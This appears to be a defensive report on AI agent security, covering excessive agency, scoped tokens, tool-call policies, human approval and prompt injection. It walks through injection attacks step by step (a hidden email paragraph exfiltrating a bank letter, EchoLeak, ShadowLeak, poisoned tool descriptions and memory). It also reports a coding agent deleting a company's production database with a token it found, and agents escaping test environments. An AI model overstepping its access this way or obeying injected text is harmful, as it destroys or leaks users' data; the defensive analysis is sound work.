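This is harder to arrange for an agent. The compiler ran fixed code, so its programmers could decide in advance which authority each write should use. In an agent, the model selects the authority based on a context that contains both the manager's words and a stranger's. If the manager gives the assistant a ticket for the payment service, an injected instruction can lead the model to use it on the wrong invoice. To give much protection, the ticket would have to be limited to one particular payment.

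### Three kinds of excess

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* provides the usual three-part division of the problem, which the 2026 edition keeps, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. OWASP defines excessive agency as the weakness that allows damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, regardless of the cause. The definition therefore covers a model that acts on false information it generated as well as one that an attacker has manipulated.

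Excessive functionality means that an agent has tools, or functions within tools, that it doesn't need. A developer who wants an agent to read documents may choose a ready-made extension that can also change and delete them. Sometimes a tool from an early trial stays connected after the team has switched to a better one. The problem is worse with open-ended tools. If an agent only needs to save a file but does so through a tool that can run any command on the computer, it can do anything a command can do.

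A tool has excessive permissions when it has more rights than it needs in the system behind it. OWASP gives the example of a tool for reading data that logs in to the database with an account that can also add, change and delete records. Another of its examples is a tool that serves one user's documents through an account that can access every user's documents.

An agent has excessive autonomy when it can take high-impact actions without anyone confirming them. OWASP's agentic list includes a principle for avoiding this, "least agency", which Aikido, a security company, summarises as granting agents only the minimum autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks.

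Restricting functionality and restricting permissions require changes in different places. If the wholesaler removes the delete function from the assistant's database tool but leaves the database key unchanged, the model can no longer propose a deletion through that tool. However, a thief with the key can still delete everything, and so can an agent that finds another way to send requests with it. Restricting the key itself prevents deletion in all these cases.

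OWASP also gives an example in which each of the three remedies works. An AI personal assistant summarises incoming mail, but the mail tool its developer chose can also send messages. A malicious email leads the model to search the mailbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The developer could have prevented this by choosing a tool that only reads mail, using an OAuth token that only permits reading, or requiring the user to press "send" on every message.

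The example is an easy case because summarising mail never requires sending any. But the wholesaler's assistant has to answer the cleaning company, so the wholesaler can't remove the send function or the permission to send. Of OWASP's three remedies, only approval by a person remains.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an agent deleted a small company's live data with no attacker involved. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to handle reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, published his own account, and news outlets filled in some of the detail. The sequence was roughly this:

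1. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* gives the date as 24 April.
2. It came across a mismatch between credentials and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.
3. It found a token and used it. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database*, PocketOS had not realised that the token allowed this kind of access.
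4. A single API call deleted the volume, which contained the live database and the recent backups. This took nine seconds.

TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Railway's API accepted the deletion without requiring confirmation. The backups were on the same volume as the original data. The tokens had such broad permissions that an agent working in staging could reach the live system.

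OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. PocketOS eventually recovered its data, according to The Verge, which also warns that some of the details come from the chatbot's own explanation. A model's account of its motives is poor evidence. The token's breadth and the missing confirmation step are more useful to examine than the agent's stated reasons, because neither depends on the model's reasoning.

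A token limited to the staging environment would have prevented the deletion, because Railway would have refused the call. A confirmation step would have given Crane a chance to stop it, provided that a person had to confirm rather than the agent. Separate backups would have made the deletion much less serious, though no harder to carry out.

The agent also seems to have come across the token, rather than receiving it from PocketOS for the task. A deployer who lists only the tools and tokens it has deliberately given an agent will therefore undercount the agent's permissions. An agent that can open files and run commands effectively has every permission attached to every credential it can find.

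Anthropic and OpenAI also disclosed in 2026 that agents had got out of test environments and hacked outside systems.

### Why agents accumulate access

A coding agent can gradually gain the power to delete a company's backups without anyone intending it, partly because the deployer doesn't know in advance what people will ask it to do. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with phone apps. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can pick the permissions it needs from a list and show them to the user at installation, and anyone can check them against the app's code. An agent has no fixed set of tasks, because users tell it what they want in ordinary language after it is deployed.

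In one example, a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 7745 in GitLab, a service where programmers track their work, that the team is working on it. The least-privilege policy for this task is short. The agent may open that issue and write in its comment box, but it may not access anything else in GitLab or the user's browser session. But nobody could have written this policy before the user made the request. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs write access. Most deployers therefore grant in advance whatever access any likely task might need.

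Narrower access is often unavailable because the vendor decides which scopes to offer, and even the narrowest may be broad. Google's read-only scope for Gmail, for example, covers every message in the mailbox, and Google offers no scope limited to a single sender. A tool that needs only the cleaning company's invoices can therefore also read the manager's letters from the bank.

Agents can also pass their access on. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* describes a pattern in which a manager agent with many privileges gives its full access to a worker agent with a narrow job. This is the easiest setup for a developer to build, because the worker always has the access it needs.

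Browser agents are the extreme case because they work inside a logged-in user's session. Token, a company that sells identity security for agents, describes one it built for its own product in The Hacker News' *We Built An Agent That Broke All of Our Security Rules* (2026). The server couldn't distinguish the agent's clicks from the user's because a session cookie doesn't identify who is operating the browser. Token could restrict the agent only because it owned the agent and the application. Token made the dashboards read-only for the agent, kept it away from secret fields, and required the user's approval before the agent saved anything.

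The websites an outside agent visits don't give it narrower permissions than its user has. If an office manager connects an assistant to a payment service through OAuth, the service can offer a token that allows only small payments. If the manager instead lets a browser agent use the bank's website, the agent can do whatever the manager can do there, which may include changing the contact address or closing the account.

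### The assistant's permissions, counted

The wholesaler can make a rough first estimate of its assistant's excess access by comparing the number of actions the credentials permit with the number a task uses. Suppose the credentials permit 16 actions across four services, and the payment service sends money only to saved payees, so adding a payee is a separate action. The manager's request to pay the cleaning company and tell them about it uses three of the 16.

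| Service | Actions permitted | Used to pay the invoice | Used by other tasks | Used by no task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | 4 | 2 (read, send) | 0 | 2 (delete, set forwarding rules) |
| Calendar | 4 | 0 | 3 (read, create, change) | 1 (delete) |
| Customer database | 5 | 0 | 1 (look up) | 4 (add, change, export, delete) |
| Payments | 3 | 1 (pay a saved payee) | 1 (view past payments) | 1 (add a payee) |
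| **Total** | **16** | **3** | **5** | **8** |

This task needs only three of the 16 permissions. Eight of the other 13 aren't used by any task, so the wholesaler can remove them without losing anything. Some of these removals greatly limit the harm an attacker can do. If the assistant can't add a payee, it can't send money to a stranger's account, even if an email has led the model to try. If it can't set forwarding rules, nobody can use it to have all future mail copied elsewhere.

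The five permissions that other tasks use are harder to remove. The assistant needs to look up customers on Tuesday but not on Monday, so a fixed token has to include that permission on both days. Removing this part of the excess requires permissions that change with the task.

A count like this is crude because it treats exporting the customer table as equal to deleting a calendar entry and ignores how much each permission covers. Paying the invoice requires reading three emails from one sender, but the token gives access to the whole mailbox. The task also requires only one payment, but the token allows any number of payments under 200 euros each, so ten wrong payments could cost the firm almost 2,000 euros. A cap on the daily total would address that problem better than any change to the list of actions.

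### Claude for Chrome

In 2026, researchers found a flaw in Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Anthropic's Claude read pages and act on sites where the user has logged in. Cutting back permissions wouldn't have prevented it. The company that found the flaw called it prompt injection, but the term "confused deputy" fits it better.

In late April, the security company LayerX showed that Claude's browser extension accepted commands without properly checking which program had sent them. Another extension in the same browser, even one to which the user had granted no permissions, could give Claude any instructions and so use its access to the user's mail and files. In May, Anthropic restricted outside callers to nine fixed tasks that it had worded itself. Three of these read the user's Gmail, calendar, and latest Google document with its comments.

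In July, Manifold Security, another security company, reported that other extensions could still start any of the nine tasks. Claude's extension started a task when it detected a click on it, without checking that the click came from a person. The Hacker News (2026) examined the current release and confirmed this. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026), the May fix changed which requests were possible without changing who could make them.

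By default, Claude asked the user before acting, so a task started by another extension would still wait for approval. If the user had turned on "Act without asking", Claude would run the task without approval, and Manifold raised its severity score from 7.7 to 9.6 out of 10 for that case.

The attack exploited ordinary software that treated a fake click as the user's request. The model then received text that Anthropic had written, and it was right to treat that text as a legitimate task. Manifold classified the attack as indirect prompt injection, although in prompt injection the text comes from an outsider. Even a model that never obeyed injected instructions would therefore have read the mailbox. The Hacker News notes that the flaw was the same whether the extension used Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet or Fable model.

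The April flaw is less clear-cut. The attacker did write the words in that case, so it was both a confused deputy (LayerX's own term) and, on most definitions, a prompt injection. The May fix stopped the attacker from supplying the words but left the confused deputy problem in place. The label matters because a defender who classifies the July flaw as prompt injection may respond by training or filtering the model, which would not help.

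It is also hard to call this over-scoped access in the usual sense, because a task that summarises Gmail has to read Gmail. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access for authority, fits better. They add that this requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request, and Claude's extension didn't have one.

Anthropic's handling of the report left the problem's status somewhat unclear. Manifold reported the problem on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day and closed it because it was already tracking the underlying problem under LayerX's report. The code had not changed in the 7 July release, and there was no patch by 14 July. The extension left beta in late August, when GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) described it as having built-in defences against prompt injection. Those defences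 are useful, but they address a different problem.

Anthropic's extension was not unusual in this. In September, the research company Forever Security demonstrated that a single malicious extension could take over the AI assistants in five products. According to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026), the extension could direct the agent in Claude in Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Opera Neon, but could not read the user's local files. In Google Chrome, it could read files and switch on the camera and microphone. Perplexity's Comet was the worst case, according to the researchers, because its maker had built the whole browser around an agent with broad powers.

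These were demonstrations, and each required the user to have already installed the malicious extension. Forever Security is the only source for three of the five findings, including the one about Claude. Still, the comparison is about as close as anyone has come to a controlled test of over-scoping, because the researchers used the same basic approach on all five products and the damage varied with each assistant's permissions.

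### Narrower tokens

Security companies and platform owners broadly agree on how deployers should limit excess access. In OWASP's announcement of its 2026 list, Michael Bargury advises deployers to limit in advance what a fooled agent can reach. Google's Android Developers guide *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* recommends few tools, each with a specific function, and human approval for every high-impact operation. Removing unused tools and choosing the narrowest available scope takes almost no effort and would remove the eight idle permissions in the wholesaler's table. For the permissions it does use, the wholesaler needs tokens limited to one task, and several standards exist for this.

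RFC 9396, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force in 2023, lets an OAuth client describe in detail what it wants to do, instead of using a short scope name such as "payments". An AI assistant could request permission to make one payment of 140 euros to a cleaning company's account. The authorisation server shows these details to a manager and issues a token that is valid only for that payment. If the assistant then tries to use the token to pay a fraudulent invoice of 180 euros, the payment service refuses.

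This approach has drawbacks. The payment service has to support such requests and check the details every time. The manager has to consent to each payment, and something has to turn the manager's request into an amount and an account number. If the model does this after reading a forged invoice, the details will be precise but wrong, and the manager will have to notice the error.

RFC 8693, published in 2020, lets a program exchange one token for another. If the wholesaler adds a sub-agent that only arranges meetings, the main assistant's software can send its own token to the authorisation server and get back one that covers only the calendar. The sub-agent receives only the second token, so injected text can't make it send mail or pay anyone. The new token can also name both the manager and the agent acting for the manager, so the calendar service can record which of them made a change.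 The standard doesn't require the server to issue a narrower token, so someone at the wholesaler has to write rules for that. Whoever controls the main assistant still has the broad token.

A token can also be audience-bound, meaning that it names the service it is meant for and every other service should refuse it. (The bound tokens described under compromised credentials instead restrict who can send them.) Since a revision in June 2025, the Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules have required a client to state which MCP server it wants a token for, and a server to accept only tokens issued for it.

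The same rules forbid an MCP server to pass a client's token on to another service. If the wholesaler's calendar server forwarded the assistant's token to the mail company, the mail company would see a valid token and couldn't tell that a different program was using it. Any limits or records tied to the assistant would become unreliable. The calendar server must instead obtain its own token, which makes it clear who is making each request. But that token may still be broad, and a broad token in an MCP server that many people use is an attractive target. The rules also offer little protection for servers on the user's own machine.

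Narrow tokens make an agent less useful because it has to stop and ask whenever a task unexpectedly requires a permission it lacks. After a few interruptions, someone will probably give it a broad token. A partial solution is to start with narrow access and widen it as needed. The November 2025 revision of MCP describes how a server can refuse a request and specify the missing scope, so that the client can ask the user for that scope alone. This limits interruptions to when the agent needs something new, though the added permissions can accumulate unless they expire.

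The relevant standards are older than today's agents, and it is not yet clear how they should fit together. In February 2026 the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of the US standards agency NIST, published a concept paper proposing a project on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. The paper set no rules but invited comments on how organisations could apply existing standards such as OAuth to these agents.

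### Rules for tool calls

A deployer can also leave the token as it is and check each tool call before it runs. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces a language for writing such checks as policies. A policy lists the tool calls an agent may make, the conditions their parameters must meet, and what should happen when a call breaks the rules. For the wholesaler, a policy might allow a payment only if the payee is on the supplier list and the day's total stays under 300 euros. It could allow mail only to addresses already in the customer database or the supplier list. Ordinary software, rather than the model, compares each call with the policy.

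The researchers tested Progent on three collections of simulated attacks, AgentDojo, ASB and AgentPoison, and reported that it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded to zero while the agents remained about as useful as before. The result is plausible because a fixed rule applies no matter how persuasive the attacker's text is. But in a benchmark the researchers can write policies for a known set of tools and tasks, which is much easier than covering whatever an office manager might ask for. A policy also can't stop an attack that uses only actions the policy allows. If the assistant may write to any customer, an injected instruction can still lead it to send one customer another's address.

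Somebody has to write the policies, and one option that Progent explores is to have a language model write them from the user's request. Christodorescu and colleagues think this is the right direction but point to a difficulty. Once the agent has read outside content, its context contains text from strangers, and a model that revises the policy at that point may be following their suggestions. Clearing the context before each new task would be safe, but the agent would forget what it had learned. (Designs that track where each piece of data came from are another way around this, and belong with the defences against prompt injection.)

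Rules of this kind need to refer to meaningful actions. "Pay this supplier 140 euros" is easy to allow or forbid. But a browser agent produces clicks and keystrokes, and a click in the same spot may open a menu on one page and delete an account on the next. Christodorescu and colleagues consider it nonsensical to write policies at that level.

Whatever the agent clicks on, the browser eventually has to send the site a request, which is much more informative than the click. A system called ceLLMate enforces its policies on these requests, using information from the site's developers about what each one does. In the GitLab example, it could allow a request to post a comment on issue 7745 and block everything else. But it needs the cooperation of the people who run each site, and working out the right policy automatically from what a user asks for is still a research problem.

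WebMCP, a draft standard that Google and Microsoft are writing, lets a site publish its actions as tools and mark each one as read-only or consequential, so an agent doesn't need to guess what a button does. As Token points out, these tools still run inside the user's session with the user's rights, so WebMCP makes the agent's actions easier to understand without limiting what it can do. Another draft standard, Web Bot Auth, lets a site verify which agent sent a request, but not whom the agent is working for. Google goes further in Chrome, where it limits the browser's agent to the sites a task requires.

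### Approval by a person

When an agent needs a dangerous permission for its ordinary work, the remaining control is to have someone confirm each use. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for this principle, which they called "separation of privilege". A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because no single accident or deception can open it. Chrome's agent asks for approval before payments and mass emails. In Claude for Chrome, the approval box was the only safeguard against another extension reaching the user's mail.

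People tend to click through approval prompts. ThaiCERT's *Chrome Extension “Claude” Poses Security Risks as Hackers Could Abuse AI*, an advisory from Thailand's computer emergency team, passes on a warning from researchers at Zenity that users may get used to granting permission without reading the details. Zenity gives no figures, but most computer users will find the risk believable. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder asked for security mechanisms that people would apply "routinely and automatically", but an approval prompt works only if the user doesn't respond to it automatically.

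The best way to keep a manager reading approval requests is to send fewer of them. Suppose the office assistant makes 60 tool calls on a working day. If it asks about each one, the manager gets 300 requests a week and will soon stop reading them. If it asks only about payments and mail to new addresses, there may be ten a week, and the manager can reasonably give each a few seconds' thought. OWASP likewise reserves approval for high-impact actions. The drawback is that the manager doesn't see any of the other calls, including those an attacker could use to do harm just by reading data.

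It also matters which software writes the confirmation message. OWASP advises developers to enforce authorisation in the systems behind the agent rather than rely on a model to decide what is allowed. If the payment service writes the message using the payee and amount in the actual payment request, neither a misled model nor a forged invoice can misrepresent those details to the manager. If the model writes it, the message may describe a payment to a stranger as the cleaning company's invoice, because the forged email described it that way.

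OWASP also lists logging and rate limits, but cautions that they reduce damage rather than prevent it. They suit harm that builds up over time, such as a series of wrong payments or a mailbox copied message by message. They would have done little for PocketOS, where a single call did all the damage in nine seconds. For actions like that, a delay probably helps more than a log. If Railway had kept deleted volumes for a few days before erasing them, Crane could have restored the database the same afternoon.

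## How prompt injection reaches an agent's tools

Prompt injection, in which a model follows text from an untrusted source as if it came from its developer or user, takes two forms. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the system, for example by telling a shop's chatbot to ignore the shop's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text in an email, web page or other source that the agent will read while carrying out someone else's request. The indirect form is the greater danger for most agents because the attacker doesn't need access to the agent. For example, anyone can email the wholesaler's manager, even though strangers can't chat with the wholesaler's office assistant.

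### The idea since 2022

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3 was asked to translate a sentence into French but followed instructions in the sentence instead. Warning the model that the text might contain such tricks did not help. A day later, the software developer Simon Willison named the problem in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). He pointed out that developers were building products by joining their own instructions to a customer's text in a single string, so whoever supplied the text could change what the product did. Within days, Twitter users got a recruitment company's bot, which used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, to make absurd statements.

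Perez and Ribeiro studied the problem in the same year and identified two attacker goals. Goal hijacking replaces the model's task with the attacker's, and prompt leaking gets the model to reveal its hidden instructions (*Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks*, 2023). At this stage the attacker was the person using the system, and the worst result was usually an embarrassing reply or a copied prompt, because the models could do little except write.

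That changed when companies connected models to search engines, mailboxes and other software. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks in which someone other than the user writes the prompt. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on their own test applications built with GPT-4. Bing Chat could read whatever page the user had open in Edge, and they found that text on the page could steer it even when the user couldn't see that text. They also described an attack on a future personal assistant that would follow instructions in an email to look through its owner's data and send messages. Such assistants are now ordinary products. Of the 37 papers on attacks that Wang and colleagues had collected by October 2025, 20 dealt with indirect injection.

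### One sequence of text

Developers tag each part of the context with a role, such as user message or tool result, but the model reads these tags as tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same sequence as the rest of the text. Providers train models to give some roles more authority than others. Nothing else prevents a model from acting on a sentence inside a tool result, so it has to infer from the whole text which parts to obey.

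*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined how models make this inference. The researchers put the same passages of ordinary web text inside the tags for each of five roles, and trained a simple classifier to recognise the role from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to 200 real conversations in which they had wrongly tagged the users' messages as tool results. In the four models they tested, the classifier still gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that these messages came from a user. The probability that they were tool results never exceeded 20%.

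The models therefore relied more on how text sounded than on its label to identify who was speaking. In a further test of 1,000 injection attempts, an agent obeyed far more often when its internal activity represented the injected command as coming from a user. This is good evidence that mistaking injected text for a user's is a large part of the problem. However, the models tested had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may distinguish the roles better.

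Ye and colleagues found a similar weakness in system prompts. The further a passage was from the start, the less the model's internal activity marked it as system text, and adding more system tags made no difference. The model may therefore give a safety rule at the end of a very long system prompt less weight than the deployer intended.

### From an email to a tool call

Suppose a stranger sends the wholesaler's office manager an email that looks like an advertisement for packaging. It also contains a paragraph, formatted so that a person won't notice it, asking for the bank's latest letter to go to an outside address. Nothing happens when the email arrives. The attack begins the next day, when the manager asks the assistant to summarise the week's mail:

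1. The model produces a tool call to read the past seven days' messages. This is exactly what the manager wanted.
2. The assistant's software fetches 40 emails and puts their text into the context. The hidden paragraph is now in the same sequence as the manager's request.
3. The model takes the paragraph for part of its task and produces a tool call to search the mailbox for the bank's letter.
4. The software attaches the mailbox token and runs the search. The letter goes into the context.
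5. The model produces another tool call, to send a message with the letter's contents to the stranger. The mail server checks the token, finds that it permits sending, and delivers the message.
6. The model writes the summary, which may not mention any of this.

The attack depends on the third step, after which every component works as designed. At that step, the model could instead have treated the paragraph as just part of the email's content and told the manager that a packaging company was asking for a bank letter. Current models often do this, but how often they fail depends heavily on the model, the task and the attacker's persistence.

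A limit on recipients, or an approval request that the manager actually read, could have blocked the fifth step of this attack. Removing the assistant's unused permissions would not have stopped it, because the attack needs only the ability to read and send mail.

### What an injection needs

A prompt injection can do harm only if the agent reads content that an outsider can write, the model follows instructions in that content, and the agent has a tool that can cause damage. Data theft also requires that the agent can access private data and has a way to send it out.

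Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an agent is at risk of data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. He leaves out the condition that the model obeys the injected text because he thinks deployers should assume that it eventually will. A deployer can therefore check all three conditions from a list of the agent's tools, without predicting how the model will behave.

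The ability to communicate externally is the hardest of the three to judge, because an agent can have it without permission to send mail. If the agent's software loads an image from a web address that the model has written, the address can carry data to whoever runs that website. A link that the user clicks can do the same. The table applies the test to four versions of the office assistant.

| What the assistant can do | Could an injection steal data? | Other harm it could do |
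|---|---|---|
| Read the mailbox and send mail to anyone | Yes | A false message in the manager's name |
| Read the mailbox and show a summary as plain text, with no links or images | Not without the manager's help | A misleading summary |
| Read the mailbox and show a summary that loads images from any website | Yes, through the request for an image | A misleading summary |
| Read suppliers' public web pages and pay saved payees | There is almost nothing private to steal | A wrong payment |

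The last row shows that the trifecta tests only for the risk of data theft. An injected prompt can still make an agent that passes the test pay the wrong supplier or delete a database, because neither action requires access to private data or a way to send data out.

A deployer can also create the dangerous combination unknowingly by connecting tools that are harmless separately. Willison blames MCP for encouraging this, since it lets people mix tools from many sources. When researchers have found this flaw in a single company's product, the company has usually fixed it by blocking the route by which data could leave. When a user combines tools from several companies, no single company can block that route for them.

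### Where the text gets in

The most familiar entry points are the pages and messages an agent retrieves while it works. In a 2025 case that Willison records, the security company PromptArmor planted instructions in an online guide for programmers. Google's coding tool Antigravity read the guide, collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, and sent them out through a browser. Attackers can also use public bug reports, because anyone can write one. According to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), Aikido found in December 2025 that some companies were putting the text of such reports directly into the prompts of agents that had credentials for their code. Aikido demonstrated the flaw on one of Google's projects, and Google fixed it within four days.

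These were researchers' demonstrations, but attackers use the technique too. *Adversarial deception* (2026), by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, reports that in March 2026 the company found programs on its platform with hidden instructions meant to mislead the AI model checking them for malicious code. The model classified programs, so the attackers presumably wanted it to misclassify theirs rather than call a tool.

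Tool descriptions are a less obvious route for prompt injection. A model chooses between tools by reading their descriptions, which the tools' suppliers write. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a poisoned description can lead an agent to misuse a different tool, even if the agent never calls the one with the poisoned description. An injected email enters the context only when the agent retrieves it, but a tool's description is there every time the model plans a step. The researchers tested five existing defences on simulated banking, travel and office tasks, using GPT-4o as the model. The attack still succeeded fairly often against all five, including the Progent policy system, for which they wrote descriptions to mislead the model that generates its policies. They poisoned about 40% of the tools in each set, far more than most attackers could expect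 to control, so the result is better evidence that the defences are weak than that the attack is likely.

A supplier can also change a tool's description after the user has approved the tool. In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs connected an agent to two MCP servers, one for WhatsApp and one that claimed to provide a random fact of the day. The second server later changed its description, and the agent then sent the user's WhatsApp history to a stranger's number. According to SmarterArticles, the attack did not require the user to approve the malicious tool, because the agent misused a WhatsApp tool that the user had already approved.

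Stored memory lets an injection last beyond the task in which it arrived. Some assistants save notes about their users and add them to the context of later conversations. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, describes a flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app. A malicious document or website could save an instruction in the app's memory, and the app would then send all the user's later conversations to the attacker. Deleting the document would not have stopped this, because the instruction was saved among the user's own preferences.

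Attackers can also reach coding agents through the files of the project they are working on. In another case from the same paper, instructions hidden in a code file led Claude Code to read secret keys and send them to an outside server. Anthropic required approval for many commands that could send data out, but had mistakenly exempted the one the attack used. Some attackers now plant configuration files, which an agent loads at the start of every session and treats as standing guidance.

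Developers expect an email to be untrustworthy, but they tend to treat tool descriptions, saved memories and configuration files as part of the agent's own setup. A defence that inspects only tool results will miss instructions that arrive by these routes. When the wholesaler installs a new tool for the assistant, it is therefore trusting the tool's supplier much as it trusts whoever wrote the system prompt.

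### Jailbreaking

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which the user is the adversary and tries to get a model to break its provider's rules, for instance by producing instructions for making a weapon. In indirect prompt injection, the user is usually the victim and may only have asked for a summary.

Willison (2024) insists that prompt injection and jailbreaking are "not the same thing", but usage varies. According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, both OWASP's 2025 list and MITRE ATLAS, a widely used catalogue of attacks on AI systems, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The grouping has some logic, since both use text written to change what a model does. Direct prompt injection also falls between the two. A customer who talks a shop's chatbot into ignoring the shop's rules is an adversarial user, as in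 jailbreaking, but the rules belong to the shop and not to the model's provider.

Willison warns that developers who think prompt injection means jailbreaking will dismiss it as the model provider's problem. The wholesaler has much more reason to worry about an attack in its manager's incoming mail than about the manager tricking the assistant into writing something offensive. A product sold as "prompt injection protection" may have been tested mainly against jailbreaking, so a buyer should ask which attacks the seller used in testing.

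### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a database attack that security engineers have known about since the 1990s. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to many databases. Suppose the wholesaler's website has a search box, and its software inserts whatever a visitor types into a SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a product name can change the command, and perhaps read or delete the whole table.

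Parameterised queries reliably prevent this attack. The programmer writes the command in advance with a blank for the search term, and the database receives the command and the term separately. The database then treats whatever the visitor types as a search term, never as part of the command.

In 2022 Willison hoped for a similar remedy for language models, with separate inputs for instructions and data. One of OpenAI's GPT-3 models already had both inputs, but text in the data input could still take control of the model. In April 2023 he added a note to his original article saying the idea looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the kinds of model then in use.

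David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads experienced engineers to expect the same kind of fix. A database handles commands and data in inherently different ways, and a parameterised query enforces that difference. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, so it has no built-in difference to enforce. He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and designing the system around it on the assumption that someone will eventually confuse it.

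The argument moves slightly too quickly from next-token prediction to the absence of any distinction. Providers do train models to treat tool results differently from user messages, and models now ignore many injected instructions that GPT-3 would have followed. But this training works only to the extent that the next attack resembles the ones in training, so it can't offer the guarantee of a correctly parameterised query, which works however clever the attacker is. The centre seems right on that narrower point. Willison had reached the same view within days of coining the term, writing in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection.

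The comparison still describes the cause well, since both attacks arise when a program mixes its owner's commands with a stranger's text. It may also hold for the history. David C recalls that SQL injection peaked around 2010, after companies had built databases into websites everywhere without protecting them, and fears a similar wave of breaches as they now add language models to most of their software. (Whether better models or better system design can solve the problem is a question about defences.)

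### EchoLeak

The best-known prompt injection flaw in a commercial product is EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, set out what an attacker needed:

- The attacker had to be able to send the employee an email. They needed no account at the company and could not query Copilot themselves.
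- The employee had to have Copilot, with its normal read access to their mail and files.
- The employee had to ask Copilot a question at some point, and Copilot had to retrieve the attacker's email while answering.
- The program that displayed Copilot's answer had to load images automatically.

Copilot could not send email on its own, so the attack used its answer to send data out. Instructions in the attacker's email led the model to include in that answer a web address containing sensitive information from the employee's data. The employee's program then requested the address to display an image, which sent the information to the attacker. Aim Security got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions, its filter for outside links, and its list of sites from which the program could load content.

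Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee did not have to open the email or follow a link. The employee did have to use Copilot, but people who have Copilot can be expected to use it.

Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June. According to SecurityWeek, the advisory rated the flaw critical and told customers they didn't need to do anything. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no case of the flaw being used against a customer.

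Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, and his list of such flaws goes back to one in ChatGPT in April 2023. Only researchers are known to have carried out the EchoLeak attack. So Reddy and Gujral go too far in calling it the first known case of someone weaponising prompt injection to take data from a production AI system. EchoLeak was more serious than most of the earlier flaws because it needed no click and affected a product that more than 10,000 businesses were using.

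A related flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email led the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that included their contents. The request came from the AI service, not the user's computer, so a company monitoring its own network and laptops for outgoing data might have seen no sign of the leak.

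### Tasks that come from what the agent reads

The definition of prompt injection seems clear when a stranger's email asks for a bank letter, but it is harder to apply when the user wants the agent to act on what it reads.

Suppose the office manager tells the assistant to do whatever the accountant asks in their latest email. The accountant asks for copies of three invoices, and the assistant sends them. The assistant has followed instructions in a tool result, but this is not prompt injection, because the manager chose to give the accountant some authority over it. If the accountant also asked for every customer's home address, most people would say the request went beyond that authority. The two requests might have the same wording and come from the same sender, so the only difference would be whether the manager meant to permit them, which the manager may never have put into words.

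Such tasks are common. Wang and colleagues call them context-dependent, citing an agent that follows a project's configuration file and one that chooses between two actions based on what it finds. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that users often give agents vague instructions and expect them to work out the rest from documents they find. It compares this with web pages, which routinely load code from other sites. A browser tracks which site each piece of code came from and can restrict what the code does, but an agent has no comparable record of where an instruction came from and no dependable way to limit the instruction's authority.

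An agent that ignored every instruction outside the user's own message would be much safer from injection, but it could not do what the manager asked. Wang and colleagues found that most benchmarks spell out the whole task in the user's prompt, which makes defences that discard everything else look more effective than they are.

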